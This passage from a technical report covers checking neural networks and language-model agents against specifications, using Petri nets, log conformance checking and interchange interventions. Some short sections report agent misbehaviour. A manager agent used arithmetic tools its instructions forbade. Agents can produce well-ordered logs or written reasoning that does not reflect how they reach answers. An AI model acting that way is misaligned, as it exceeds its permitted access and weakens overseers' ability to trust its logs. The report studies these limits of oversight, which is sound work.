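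A reachability check can catch the mistake only if it is based on the intended function. For example, a net that starts with tokens in B1 and C1 can reach a marking with a token in Y1 if it computes OR, but not if it computes XOR. Four such checks, one for each combination of inputs, determine the function.

The reset makes this test useless, because it makes each of the six markings reachable from every other in both nets. The version with read arcs and a pending place avoids this problem, provided that each reset replaces both inputs and the output in a single firing. The input tokens then remain when the output token appears, so the author can require that B1, C1 and Y1 never all hold tokens at the same time.

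The incidence matrix can also reveal the mistake. If a series of firings leads from one marking to another, the number of times each transition fires must solve a set of linear equations, which Murata calls the state equation. For the XOR net to get from B1 and C1 to Y1, the only solution is for t₀₀ to fire −½ times and the other three transitions ½ time each, which is impossible, so Y1 is unreachable. In the OR net, one firing of t₁₁ solves the equations. The state equation can prove that a marking is unreachable but not that it is reachable, because in larger nets the equations may have a whole-number solution even though every order of firings leaves some transition without a token it needs.

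Reachability has been used to find errors in causal models since the early 1990s. *Verification of causal models using petri nets* (Portinale, 1992) defines the meaning of a causal model through a deterministic Petri net and states the criteria for a correct model as reachability questions. It also gives an algorithm that looks for errors by simulating the net backwards. In the XOR example, simulating the correct net backwards from a token in Y1 leads to two possible inputs, B0 with C1 and B1 with C0. Doing the same with the OR net also leads to B1 with C1, which reveals the fault.

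Portinale considered such checks especially important while people are still collecting the knowledge for a model. These checks test the model against its author's criteria, so a causal model of a neural network could pass them all and still describe the network incorrectly.

### Interventions on a net

An experimenter can intervene on a variable in a net by cutting the arcs that would put tokens in that variable's places, then fixing the marking of those places by hand. The rest of the net stays the same.

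In the nets for specifications A and B, setting c₁ to 0 means cutting the arcs into "c₁ is 0" and "c₁ is 1" and putting a single token in "c₁ is 0". On the input 011, the nets then give the same outputs as the equations, 110 for A and 010 for B.

Copied tokens make it easy to intervene incorrectly. In B, c₁ affects both c₂ and the middle output bit, so the net has to copy its token. If the experimenter changes only the copy for the middle output bit, c₂ still receives a 1 and B outputs 110, just like A. The experimenter has to change the token before the net copies it, or change every copy before c₂ fires.

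Delbianco, Tohmé and Bodanza (2026), in *From Type to Token*, connect interventions on Petri nets with the do-operator, Judea Pearl's standard notation for interventions on causal models. They study the causes of individual events, such as one person's illness, rather than averages over a population. They start from a Bayesian network in which every variable is 0 or 1. A Bayesian network is a causal diagram together with the probability of each variable's values given its direct causes.

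Their translation uses one place for each variable, where a token means 1 and an empty place means 0. For each variable, they find the smallest sets of direct causes that can make it 1. Each set becomes a transition that reads the places of those causes and puts a token in the variable's place. By the theorem, a variable has a non-zero probability of being 1 after an intervention exactly when the altered net can reach a marking with a token in that variable's place.

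The theorem depends on a monotonicity condition with two parts. First, if some combination of causes makes it possible for a variable to be 1, turning on more causes must not make it impossible. Second, a variable must be 0 when all its direct causes are 0. AND and OR satisfy the condition, but XOR doesn't, because turning on the second input changes the result from 1 to 0. Translating XOR anyway would produce one transition that reads B and another that reads C. With both inputs on, either transition could put a token in Y, so the net would compute OR, the same mistake that came from moving one arc.

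The carries in specifications A and B satisfy the condition, but the XOR that produces each output bit does not, so the theorem does not cover either specification as a whole. Delbianco and colleagues leave non-monotone mechanisms as an open problem.

Giving each variable two places, one for each value, avoids this problem if the specification has no randomness. If each cause of a variable has a token in the place for its correct value, only the transition for that combination of values can fire, and it puts a token in the place for the variable's correct value. Repeating this argument for each variable, with causes before effects, shows that the net and the equations agree, with or without an intervention.

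The theorem also needs a restriction on the starting marking. Delbianco and colleagues represent an individual case by putting a token in the place of every variable that is 1 in that case, including variables that are effects of others. But their transitions read tokens without removing them. Suppose Y is always equal to T, both are 1, and someone sets T to 0. The token in Y's place remains, so Y still counts as 1 when it should be 0. The proof relies on an effect getting its token from a firing, so it works if only the variables without causes, and any variable the experimenter sets to 1, hold tokens at the start.

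Even then, the theorem covers only which outcomes are possible, not how probable they are. If T leads to Y in 99% of cases in one Bayesian network and in 1% of cases in another, both networks can translate into the same net. Delbianco and colleagues acknowledge this and use a separate statistical method to estimate the size of an effect from similar cases. The distinction disappears in a deterministic model, where every probability is 0 or 1, but it matters when a language model picks its next word at random or a specification allows a certain rate of error.

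### Tokens with data and transitions with random timing

In a plain net, all the tokens in a place are identical, and the net doesn't specify how long events take or how likely they are. In a coloured net, each token carries data, and a transition can require particular values before it fires. In a stochastic net, each transition that can fire has a random delay, and the one with the shortest delay fires first.

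The Safeguarded AI programme at ARIA, a British government agency that funds research, uses a type of net that combines both features with quantities that change continuously. Everdij and Blom developed this type of net at the Dutch National Aerospace Laboratory in the early 2000s to estimate the risk of mid-air collisions, which are too rare to measure by observation. An undated article from the programme, hosted by Ink & Switch, builds several example nets.

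In one example, a supplier refills a customer's nitrogen tank and sends a new order each time the customer has used 8 units. Some nitrogen also boils off. If enough does, the tank empties before the customer has used 8 units, so no order goes out and the net deadlocks. A plain net is enough to find this fault, but the supplier needs a net with random delays to estimate how often a tank will run dry when two customers share one tanker.

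The extra detail makes proof harder because an exhaustive check needs a finite number of states, and a token that carries a continuous quantity such as pressure can have infinitely many. According to the article, formal guarantees for such nets are an open research problem. Simulation can estimate probabilities instead, although ordinary random sampling would need billions of runs to measure a risk of one in a billion. The article mentions faster sampling methods that use the net's structure.

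The controllers in the original air-traffic models were people and fixed procedures, while those in ARIA's programme are neural networks. The programme aims to model an AI-controlled system together with its surroundings, and to state safety requirements for both. A Petri net of this kind could show that a decision would let a tank run dry, but it would not describe the steps inside the neural network that led to the decision.

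## Getting a Petri net from a trained system

The exclusive-or net came from a human-written program, but a net for a trained system has to come from the system itself. One way is to translate every operation the system performs into places and transitions, which covers the internal steps but produces enormous nets. Another is to record what the system does as a series of events, then test whether a specified net allows that series. Recording takes little effort, but it covers only the steps that someone can record.

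### Translating a small binary network

Tarraf and colleagues translated a binary neural network, which computes its answers with weights and activations that are all +1 or −1. Theirs has two inputs, two hidden neurons (units between the input and the output) and one output neuron. They trained it on exclusive-or, with +1 for "true" and −1 for "false". The network computes an answer in four steps:

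1. Each hidden neuron multiplies the two input bits by its two weights and adds the products.
2. It takes the sign of the sum, counting zero as positive. This is its activation.
3. It multiplies the activation by a third weight.
4. The output neuron adds the two results and takes the sign.

Each step becomes a segment of the net, with a place for each possible output value and a transition for each possible combination of input values. A product can be −1, 0 or 1, so the segment that adds two products has 3 × 3 = 9 transitions and five places for the sums from −2 to 2.

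The six weights have only 2⁶ = 64 possible settings, and we can work out by hand that only two of them solve the task. These two are the same except that the hidden neurons are swapped. In both, one hidden neuron weights the inputs by +1 and −1, the other weights them by −1 and +1, and both weights in step 3 are −1.

| Input | Activation of neuron 1 | Activation of neuron 2 | Sum at the output | Answer |
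|---|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | +1 | +1 | −2 | −1 |
| 01 | −1 | +1 | 0 | +1 |
| 10 | +1 | −1 | 0 | +1 |
| 11 | +1 | +1 | −2 | −1 |

The first neuron's activation is −1 only when the second bit alone is 1, and the second neuron's is −1 only when the first bit alone is 1. This suggests a specification with two intermediate variables, "only the second bit is 1" and "only the first bit is 1", whose last step is an OR. A specification that ends in XOR instead gives the same answers, because no real input makes both variables true. Putting a token in the "−1" place of both neurons distinguishes the two specifications. The sum at the output becomes +2 and the answer is "true", which matches OR, while XOR would give "false".

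The exact net makes this experiment easy to run, but it only restates the network's equations, so it supplies neither the specification nor the alignment map.

### Translating the training as well

Tarraf and colleagues also translated the training procedure, which needs finer weights than +1 and −1. Training therefore keeps a 32-bit floating-point number for each weight, and the number's sign determines the binary weight. The Petri net stores each bit of the number in a pair of places.

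After each answer, the net computes the hinge loss, a measure of error equal to max(0, 1 − yz), where y is the correct answer and z is the sum at the output. Since z can only be −2, 0 or 2, the loss is 0, 1 or 3. Further segments work out how much the loss changes with each weight and multiply this by a learning rate between 0.1 and 0.9 to get the amount to subtract from that weight.

That subtraction is by far the most complicated part of the net. It compares the two numbers bit by bit, shifts their digits until they line up, adds or subtracts with a carry, shifts the result back and computes a new exponent. The six weights update concurrently, and the next input loads only when all six have finished.

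### What the tools checked and what simulation checked

Tarraf and colleagues built the net in Workcraft, a program for drawing, simulating and verifying such models. They checked its properties in different ways:

| Property | Method |
|---|---|
| The net is 1-safe | Workcraft's default check |
| The net never deadlocks | Mpsat, a verification tool that works on unfoldings |
| Tokens move through the segments correctly | Simulation |
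| Events happen in the right causal order | Simulation |
| The net can return to earlier markings | Simulation and the design of the net |
| Only one of several competing transitions fires | Extra places that enforce it |

The Mpsat result covers every marking the net can reach, so it is stronger evidence than simulation, which covers only the runs someone tries. Causal order is among the properties supported only by simulation. In the simulated runs, the output sum came before the prediction, the prediction before the loss, and the loss before the weight updates. An unfolding would show whether each of these events needs a token from the one before.

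The third row matters most for correctness, since even the exclusive-or net whose misplaced arc made it compute OR passes the first two checks.

Tarraf and colleagues then compared the net with an ordinary program for the same network over 100 epochs, or passes through the four inputs. They added a place with 100 tokens to make the net stop after the 100th epoch, so the net they ran, unlike the one they had verified, was not 1-safe.

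### The net departs from the network

Tarraf and colleagues gave the reference program the same initial weights and learning rate that the net had generated at random. The rest of the training was deterministic, so a faithful net should have had the same loss as the program throughout. The losses matched at first but started to diverge around epoch 3, and by the end the net's loss was roughly 10% lower.

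The net was supposed to match the program, so even a lower loss is a discrepancy. Tarraf and colleagues trace it to the weight updates. The net's restriction of weights to between −2 and 2 doesn't explain it, because a weight that starts within those limits never leaves them. The learning rule stops changing a weight once its size exceeds 1, and at the learning rate in this comparison, 0.6, no update is larger than 0.6.

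The weight-update segment and the complete Petri net had both passed their checks. Those checks don't examine the network itself, so anyone who proves something about a translated model needs separate evidence that the translation is correct.

Average loss is also a coarse way to collect that evidence. A network that solves exclusive-or has a loss of 0 on 00 and 11 and a loss of 1 on the other two inputs, for an average of 0.5. If we flip one weight so that the second neuron weights both inputs by −1, the network computes OR and gets 11 wrong, but its average loss is still 0.5. Comparing the result of each operation is a stricter test, which Tarraf and colleagues made possible by building a recording instrument into the net.

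### How large the translated net is

The complete net has 8,243 places, 12,598 transitions and 71,370 arcs, or 92,211 elements in all. Each of the six weight updates takes 13,810 elements, so together they make up 90% of the net.

The segments that compute an answer contain about 4,500 elements, or 5% of the total. The other 95% are used only for training. About 4,200 of the 4,500 hold the six 32-bit weights and reduce them to their signs. Only the signs matter after training, so a net for the finished network would need about 360 elements, plus places for six fixed signs.

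Checking a trained network against a specification requires only this small part. The training part would matter for a different question, such as whether an update can turn a correct network into an incorrect one.

Tarraf and colleagues also estimate the size of Petri nets for larger networks. Their smallest network for MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits, has 784 inputs, 128 hidden neurons and 10 outputs. They estimate that its Petri net would have 2.3 billion elements, and describe the growth in size as a "combinatorial explosion".

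The growth in their own estimates is milder, in proportion to the number of weights. They divide the number of elements in the small net by four (two inputs times two hidden neurons), which gives about 23,053. They then multiply this by the MNIST network's 101,632 weights to get their estimate. With 256 hidden neurons, the network has twice as many weights, and the estimate doubles to 4.7 billion elements.

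The multiplication also seems to give an overestimate, because the small network has six weights, not four. Dividing by six gives about 15,400 elements per weight and a total of 1.6 billion for the MNIST network.

On the other hand, the estimate keeps every segment at its original size, although Tarraf and colleagues note that some segments must expand. The sums are the clearest case. If a neuron adds its products one at a time, with a transition for every combination of running total and next product, two inputs need nine transitions but 784 inputs need about 1.8 million. Counting arcs and places, this adds roughly a billion elements for the 128 neurons. The number of transitions grows with the square of the number of inputs, which is still not combinatorial. Storing the totals in binary would avoid most of this growth.

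The bigger problem is the number of markings. In the small net, each weight has 31 bits that can vary, so the six weights alone have 2¹⁸⁶ possible settings, or about 10⁵⁶. Listing every marking is therefore infeasible even for a network with two hidden neurons.

Tsetlin machines are easier to translate, and Chan, Wheeldon, Shafik and Yakovlev (2024) modelled them as 1-safe nets before the work on binary networks. A Tsetlin machine learns logical rules, each an AND of input bits and their negations, and classifies an input by counting which rules hold. It has no real-valued weights, so its net doesn't need the floating-point segments, and its rules are readable without translation. *Verifying Properties of Tsetlin Machines* (Przybysz, Bhattarai and colleagues, 2023) encodes such machines exactly as logical formulas and uses a solver to check properties such as whether two machines are equivalent,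 which concerns only their outputs.

### Replaying a log on a specified net

Translation is hopeless for a system built on a large language model, but such systems often leave detailed logs. Researchers in process mining developed methods for using logs like these, mainly to study business procedures such as handling an order. They use the term "conformance checking" for comparing a log with a specified model.

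Rodríguez-Flores, García-Bañuelos and colleagues (2026), in *Secure Conformance Checking using Token-based Replay and Homomorphic Encryption*, describe one of the main methods, token replay. Each event in the log fires the transition of the same name. If a transition lacks a token that it needs, the method supplies one, counts it as missing and carries on. At the end, it counts the tokens left over. With p tokens produced, c consumed, m missing and r remaining, the fitness of the log is

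½(1 − m/c) + ½(1 − r/p).

For example, a net for an agent that must retrieve data, compute a result and answer, in that order, has four places in a row: "start", "retrieved", "computed" and "done". The log might contain only "retrieve" and "answer".

1. The net begins with a token in "start", which counts as produced.
2. "Retrieve" consumes that token and produces one in "retrieved".
3. "Answer" needs a token in "computed", which is empty. The method supplies one, counts it as missing, and lets "answer" consume it and produce a token in "done".
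4. The method consumes the token in "done" to close the run. The token in "retrieved" remains.

That makes 3 tokens produced, 3 consumed, 1 missing and 1 remaining, so the fitness is ½(1 − 1/3) + ½(1 − 1/3) = 2/3. (Leaving out the first token produced and the last one consumed, as some worked examples do, would give 1/2.)

The missing token also helps locate the fault. According to *A Task Taxonomy for Conformance Checking* (2025), analysts read such a token as a sign that the process skipped a required activity, which here is "compute".

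The score itself is a poor guide to how serious a fault is:

| Log | Produced | Consumed | Missing | Remaining | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| retrieve, compute, answer | 4 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| retrieve, answer | 3 | 3 | 1 | 1 | 2/3 |
| compute, retrieve, answer | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3/4 |
| retrieve, compute, compute, answer | 5 | 5 | 1 | 1 | 4/5 |
| retrieve, compute, compute, answer, answer | 6 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 5/6 |

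The last log contains two faults but scores higher than the one above it. The second "compute" fires with a supplied token and puts a second token in "computed". The second "answer" then uses that token, so it isn't flagged as a fault. Rodríguez-Flores and colleagues call this token flooding. It can happen even if the net is 1-safe, because supplying tokens breaks the net's rules.

Another method, alignment, looks for the complete run of the net that best matches the log. *Rewarding Structural Conformance of Reasoning using Process Mining* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2025) counts the steps that appear in only the log or only the run, divides by the count if nothing matched, and subtracts the result from 1. For the log "retrieve, answer", only "compute" is unmatched, and the count if nothing matched would be 2 + 3 = 5. The fitness is therefore 1 − 1/5 = 4/5, compared with 2/3 under token replay.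 A requirement such as "fitness above 0.75" has to name the method, because this log meets it under alignment but not under token replay.

A net that allows any activity at any time has perfect fitness on every log, so process miners also measure precision, which is low if the net allows a lot of behavior that isn't in the log. If such a net allows three activities at every step and the log contains one trace, its precision is 1/3.

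### Logs of language-model agents

A language-model agent is a program that lets a language model take actions, such as searching files or calling a calculator, and feeds the results back to the model. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reviews 90 studies, published between 2024 and August 2026, of the logs that agents leave.

A log is better evidence if the software around the model writes it. In *CXBench* (2026), a benchmark for customer-service agents, this software adds each message, tool call and result to a history that it never overwrites. The benchmark uses the order of events to check rules about which steps must come first. It also distinguishes calls the agent requested from calls the software made, since otherwise the agent could get credit for a step it never took.

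Some faults appear in a system's logs but not in its final answers. In *AgentLTL*, Elkoussy and Perez (2026) give the example of an agent that answers questions about code. It gives the same correct answer in two runs, but in one it searches and reads the files first, and in the other it looks nothing up. Elkoussy and Perez write the required procedure as rules in a form of temporal logic and score each log by the weighted share of rules it satisfies. All seven language models they tested broke rules about the overall order of tool calls more than any other kind.

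They also used the score as a training reward for a small model, and compliance rose by 17.5 percentage points on procedures it had not trained on. This is useful for making an agent compliant, but it makes a well-ordered log weaker evidence of how the agent reaches its answers, because the model has learned to produce such logs.

One can also derive a model from the logs. Fournier, Limonad and David (2025), in *Agentic AI Process Observability*, ran a calculator application 290 times on the formula 1 + 2 − 3 × 4 / 5. A manager agent was supposed to delegate the work to other agents, and its instructions forbade it to use the arithmetic tools. In most runs it used them anyway. The application had no technical restriction on its access to them, and the fix was to give that agent an explicit empty list of tools.

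Fournier and colleagues also give a formula for how many runs such a study needs. By this formula, it takes 299 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing, at least once, a path that occurs in 1% of runs. With 290 runs, the chance of missing it is 5.4%.

Petri nets derived from agent logs tend to be too permissive. *Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) applied three standard algorithms to ten collections of logs. One of them, the Inductive Miner, produced nets with nearly perfect fitness on all ten, but their precision was only between 0.10 and 0.46. Nets from the older Alpha Miner fit the logs poorly, with a fitness of at most 0.63.

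Cho and colleagues' method produces a simpler model, with one state for each kind of action. The model allows an action if that action directly follows the previous one somewhere in the logs. On tau2-bench, a set of customer-service tasks, they built one such model from the combined logs of four language models, and it fitted each of the four perfectly. They argue that the tools and tasks shape the order of actions more than the language model does. Pooling the logs also makes a good fit more likely. The model still rejected 93% of airline-task logs in which two neighbouring actions had been swapped. But because four networks with different weights all fit it, a perfect fit is very weak evidence about what happens inside any one of them.

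### Why a fitting log does not show causation

Suppose an agent retrieves a price list, computes a total, and then gives an answer it remembered from training. Its log is "retrieve, compute, answer", which has a fitness of 1. An agent that uses the computed total produces the same log. In the net, "answer" needs a token that "compute" produces, but the replay tests only whether "answer" came after "compute", not whether the agent's answer depended on the total.

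Elkoussy and Perez narrow this gap by requiring that every file path, number or name in the answer also appear in some tool result. An agent would still pass if it already knew the answer and the lookup had no effect on what it wrote. To detect this, someone has to alter the tool's result and see whether the answer changes.

When one event follows another, the first may have caused the second, something else may have caused both, or the software may simply run them in that order. *The WHY in Business Processes* (2023) makes this point about process mining in general, where most methods infer the structure of a process from the order of events. The paper instead applies an algorithm called LiNGAM, which uses statistical patterns in the timing of activities to infer the direction of cause and effect.

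Such methods depend on assumptions. Standard LiNGAM, for example, assumes that no unrecorded factor influences several recorded ones. An agent fits this assumption poorly, because the language model chooses every action and its internal state isn't in the log. Logs may still predict failures well without revealing their causes. Cho and colleagues' best failure predictor gives a failed run a higher risk score than a successful one 94% of the time.

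The order of events is even less informative inside a network, because a network processes its layers in the same order on every input. If it computes the carry c₁ a layer before the carry c₂, a log of those events always lists c₁ before c₂, under both specifications A and B.

Wang and colleagues make a similar distinction in their survey. They hold that associations across many runs make a suspected cause of failure plausible, while changing the suspected step and rerunning the later ones tests it directly. The DoVer system runs this test on agents by editing a message, instruction or plan that may have caused a failure, rerunning everything after it, and checking whether the outcome changes.

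### Changing an agent's written reasoning

*Project Ariadne* (Khanzadeh, 2026) applies the same idea to the reasoning an agent writes out before it answers. It treats each written step as a variable in a structural causal model. Each step depends on the question and the earlier steps, and the answer depends on the question and all the steps.

The experiments used an agent based on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. Khanzadeh replaced the agent's first step with one that contradicted it, let the agent continue from there, and had another language model rate how similar the new answer was to the original. He counted a violation if the answer stayed nearly the same despite a strong contradiction.

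| Type of question | Average similarity of the answers | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 0.938 | 92% |
| Science | 0.970 | 96% |
| Mathematics | 0.671 | 20% |

In one case, the planted step denied that humans cause global warming, yet the final answer still had a similarity of 0.97 to the original. Khanzadeh concludes that on factual questions the written reasoning is mostly "Reasoning Theater", and that the answer comes from what the model learned in training.

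The size of the study is unclear. The description of the set-up gives 500 questions, but the discussion and conclusion report an overall violation rate of 76.7% across 30 reasoning traces. The rounded rates for the three types of question (92%, 96% and 20%) can't all come from those 30, because they require at least 12, 23 and 5 traces, or 40 in total. These figures are best treated as preliminary.

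The experiment also doesn't support so strong a conclusion. The agent wrote new versions of all the later steps, and Khanzadeh reports that it often noticed the contradiction and returned to its original view. An unchanged answer could therefore mean either that the agent ignored its written reasoning, or that it corrected the reasoning, for example by writing "that premise is wrong, humans do cause warming", and then followed it. To tell these apart, an experimenter would also have to control the later steps, for instance by fixing them so that they agree with the planted one.

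## Testing the specification by swapping internal states

Changing an agent's written reasoning is a blunt intervention because the agent rewrites everything that follows. Inside a neural network, an experimenter can replace a few activations and let the rest of the computation run as usual. In an interchange intervention, the experimenter takes the replacement activations from the network's run on another input and uses the specification to predict what should happen.

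### What it means for the two to match

The definition of causal abstraction uses two maps. The state map, τ, translates a complete state of the network into values for the variables of the specification. The intervention map, ω, translates an intervention on the network into one on the specification. The specification is a causal abstraction of the network if, for every intervention I that ω covers,

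τ(state of the network after I) = state of the specification after ω(I).

We can intervene on the network and translate the result, or translate the intervention and apply it to the specification. Both methods should give the same result.

Both maps follow from the alignment map. As Geiger and colleagues define it, an alignment map sorts the network's activations into separate groups, one for each variable, plus a leftover group that corresponds to no variable. Each variable also has a rule that computes its value from its group's activations. The intervention map is defined only for interventions that set whole groups.

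Ordinary runs can supply the rules for the intermediate variables. If the carry is 0 on the input 010, then its group's activations on that input mean "the carry is 0". If an input with a carry of 1 produces the same activations in that group, no rule can work and the abstraction fails at once. Activations that no input produces have no meaning under this scheme, which is one reason to take replacement values from real runs instead of inventing them.

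Many different activations can stand for the same value, which can lead to false claims. Geiger and colleagues describe a network that returns the larger of two positive numbers, a and b. It computes a − b and b − a, replacing each with 0 if negative, and a + b. The output is half the sum of these three activations. On (7, 4), the activations are 3, 0 and 11, and the output is 7. Their short model has one intermediate variable, "a is at least as large as b", and returns a if it is true and b if it is false. They align the variable with the first two activations and present the model as a causal abstraction of the network.

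A single swap refutes this. On (2, 5), the first two activations are 0 and 3, so the variable is false. If we put these values into the run on (7, 4), the model predicts an output of 4, but the network returns (0 + 3 + 11)/2 = 7. The values from (1, 9), which also make the variable false, give 9.5. The two activations store how far apart the numbers are, and the last step uses that distance.

### One swap, step by step

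For the three-bit increment, a test of the carry into the top bit goes as follows:

1. Choose the variable, here c₂, the carry into the top bit.
2. Choose where the network may store it, for example in the activations after the first MLP, at the position where the network produces the top output bit.
3. Run the network on a base input, 011.
4. Run it on a source input, 010, and record the activations at the chosen place.
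5. Run the base input again with the recorded activations in that place.
6. Compare the output with the one that the specification gives when c₂ takes its value from the source.

| Run of the specification | c₂ | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Base, 011 | 1 | 100 |
| Source, 010 | 0 | 011 |
| Base with c₂ from the source | 0 | 000 |

The top output bit should change from 1 to 0, and the other two should stay at 0. The predicted output, 000, is the wrong answer for both inputs, so a network is unlikely to produce it unless the swap changed the carry and nothing else. An output of 100 would mean the swap had no effect. An output of 011 would mean the chosen place holds enough information to determine the source's whole answer.

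This swap can't distinguish specification A from specification B, because c₂ affects only the top output bit in both. To tell them apart, the experimenter has to swap the lower carry, c₁, which here means setting it to 0, as in the earlier comparison of A and B.

### Scoring many swaps

Interchange intervention accuracy is the share of such swaps after which the network's output matches the specification's prediction. If the base and the source are always the same input, the swaps change nothing, so the score is the network's ordinary accuracy.

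The next table shows the top output bit after four swaps of c₂. The last three columns are for networks that all add 1 correctly but use the chosen place differently.

| Base | Source | Predicted | Place stores the carry | Place stores the finished output bit | Place has no effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 011 | 010 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 011 | 110 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 111 | 100 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
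| 001 | 111 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| **Accuracy** | | | **100%** | **50%** | **0%** |

The scores are the same over all 24 ordered pairs in which the base and source have different carries. The first pair alone could not have distinguished the carry from the finished output bit, because that requires a source whose top input bit differs from the base's.

For a variable with two values, people usually give 50% as the chance level, since a network that answered at random or always gave the same answer would match half the predictions. A place with no effect scores 0%, because the specification predicts a change for every one of these pairs. If the experimenter used all 64 pairs, the same place would score 62.5%, because in 40 of them both inputs have the same carry and the specification predicts no change.

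The chance level is lower when the output has more possible values. Stanford AI Lab uses the example of a network that may add three numbers by first adding two of them. If the base input is 1, 3 and 5 and the source input is 4, 5 and 6, replacing the base's first sum with the source's should give 9 + 5 = 14. A wrong guess about where the network stores that sum would seldom produce 14 by luck.

### Searching for the variable

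So far we have assumed that the experimenter knows which activations encode each variable. But a network often spreads a variable over many activations and uses each activation to encode several variables. *Distributed alignment search* looks for the variable in a combination of activations.

*Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* introduced the method using the two-activation network for "both inputs are true" from the start of this report. On the base (0, 1), the activations are −0.34 and 0.94. On the source (1, 1), they are 0.60 and 1.28. Suppose the specification has a variable that copies the first input. Swapping in its source value should change the answer to "true", because both inputs then count as true. If we swap the first activation alone, the output is 0.60 + 0.94 − 1.8 = −0.26, which still counts as "false".

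The network stores the two inputs separately, but along axes rotated 20° from its activation axes. Once we undo this rotation, one axis holds exactly the first input and the other exactly the second. Swapping the values along the first axis gives the predicted answer.

In general, let h_b and h_s be the lists of activations for the base and the source, written as vectors, and let R be a rotation matrix. The experimenter decides how many dimensions, r, the variable may occupy, and takes the first r columns of R, called R_r. The activations after the swap are

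h = h_b + R_r(R_rᵀh_s − R_rᵀh_b).

R_rᵀh_s gives the source's coordinates along the chosen directions, and R_rᵀh_b gives the base's. The formula moves the base by the difference along those directions and leaves every other direction unchanged. In the example, r is 1, and the single direction is (0.94, 0.34). The base's coordinate along it is 0 and the source's is 1, so the swap adds (0.94, 0.34) to (−0.34, 0.94). The result is (0.60, 1.28), and the output rises to 0.08, which counts as "true".

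To find the rotation R, the experimenter freezes the network's weights and generates many pairs of inputs, each labelled with the output the specification predicts after the swap. Gradient descent, the procedure that trains networks, then adjusts R until the network's outputs after the swaps match the labels as often as possible. The experimenter still has to choose the layer and the number of dimensions. The experimenter can also use the same labels to train a network to follow the specification, by fixing the alignment and adjusting the weights instead. The Stanford AI Lab article calls this technique interchange intervention training.

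*Finding Alignments* tested the search on small networks that decide whether two pairs of objects stand in the same relation. The best rotations matched a specification with one variable per pair in 100% of swaps, compared with 60% for the best groups of individual activations found by brute-force search.

Those scores are likely to be too high, because they come from the same pairs that trained the rotations and each is the best of three attempts. Maximising a score on a set of pairs partly fits the rotation to those pairs. Scoring the final rotation on pairs that were not used to train or select it would correct this.

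Even with held-out pairs, a search can find a direction that controls the output but isn't the variable in question. In tests on networks with random weights, which can't do the task, accuracy stayed at about 50% in small networks but rose once the hidden layer was far larger than the input. This happens because more activations give the search more random structure to exploit. A high score is therefore stronger evidence for the specification when the same search fails on an untrained network of the same size and on specifications known to be wrong.

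They also checked whether a variable they had found was made of simpler ones. In a language model trained to judge whether one sentence implies another, they found a perfect match for a variable recording whether one word implies another, as "taxi" implies "car". A second search inside that variable's subspace found the identity of the word with an accuracy of 97% or 98%, so the network seemed to store the two words there rather than the relation between them. In the network that compares pairs, the same kind of search had an accuracy of about 50%, which suggests that this network does store whether two items match.

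### The binary-increment study

Lu and colleagues used the method to look for the retrieved input bit (Bprev), the carry (Cin) and the output bit (Yout), the three variables of their increment specification. Each transformer had two layers, two attention heads per layer, 128 activations per position and 403,840 parameters. The researchers trained five copies from different random starts for each number of bits.

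For numbers of up to 16 bits, training used half of all possible numbers and testing used the other half. For 20 and 24 bits, the training and test numbers both came from a random pool of 50,000. The transformers got every test number completely right. At 16 bits, they had memorised the training numbers after about 1,800 steps but needed about 18,600 to handle new ones, a delay known as grokking.

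Other designs with the same number of parameters failed. Two types of recurrent network and Mamba, a newer design that also reads its input in sequence, got between 5% and 7% of new 16-bit numbers right. Lu and colleagues connect this with a theorem that such networks need at least 2ⁿ internal states for n-bit numbers. The theorem can't explain the failures at 16 bits, because n bits of memory already provide 2ⁿ states and the larger of the two recurrent networks had 258 numbers in its internal state. The cause is more likely to be in the training.

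#### Where the search found each variable

For each variable, position and candidate place, Lu and colleagues trained a rotation on 2,000 pairs and scored it on 1,000 others. Each variable had one direction and differed between the two inputs of every pair. The averages for 16 bits were:

| Place | Bprev | Cin | Yout |
|---|---|---|---|
| After attention, layer 1 | **0.98** | 0.53 | 0.52 |
| After MLP, layer 1 | 0.83 | **0.96** | 0.59 |
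| After attention, layer 2 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.64 |
| After MLP, layer 2 | 0.66 | 0.92 | **0.97** |

Each variable scored highest where the authors had predicted. The best scores fell slightly from 8 to 24 bits, going from 0.99 to 0.97 for the retrieved bit, 0.98 to 0.95 for the carry, and 0.99 to 0.96 for the output bit. A one-layer transformer scored only 0.61 on its worst variable.

The carry scored 0.53 after the first attention layer because the search found the retrieved bit there instead. Swapping that bit would flip the output in about half of the pairs and so score about 0.5. A swap that did nothing would have scored 0.

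Of the three high scores, the one for the carry is the most informative, because a network could get the right answers without ever computing the carry as a separate value. We would expect the 0.97 for Yout whatever steps came before, because after the second MLP the network needs only a weighted sum to get its answer. Any network that answers correctly must therefore have a direction there that determines the output bit.

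Lu and colleagues also compared reading a variable with changing it. Linear probes, simple classifiers trained on the activations, recovered each variable with at least 97% accuracy. But when the researchers swapped states along the probes' directions, the network matched the specification in only 68% to 82% of cases. When they swapped individual activations, it matched in 59% to 73%. So the direction from which a variable can be read is not always the one the network uses.

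#### The controls

A high score supports the specification only if a wrong specification scores low. In the study, replacing the XOR in the output equation with AND or OR lowered the score for Yout to 0.52 and 0.54, respectively. The correct specification scored about 0.50 on untrained networks. On a network trained to subtract 1, the increment specification scored 0.97 for the retrieved bit, which both tasks need, and about 0.5 for the carry and the output.

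Some of these numbers are hard to reconcile with the procedure in the paper, although they look like what good controls should give. XOR and OR differ only when the input bit is 1 and a carry reaches it. For the top bit of a 16-bit number, this happens for one number in 65,536. A direction that stores the XOR should therefore match OR nearly as well when the pairs are drawn uniformly, as the paper reports they were. We would expect an average of about 0.95 over the positions, not 0.54.

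The other two variables have a similar problem. Their scores stayed at 0.98 and 0.96 under the wrong output equations, but they should have dropped, because Lu and colleagues' formula compares final outputs and every prediction passes through the output equation. For example, if a swap puts in an input bit of 1 where no carry arrives, the network outputs 1, while the specification with AND predicts 0. Lu and colleagues instead take the unchanged scores as a sign that the method checks each variable independently.

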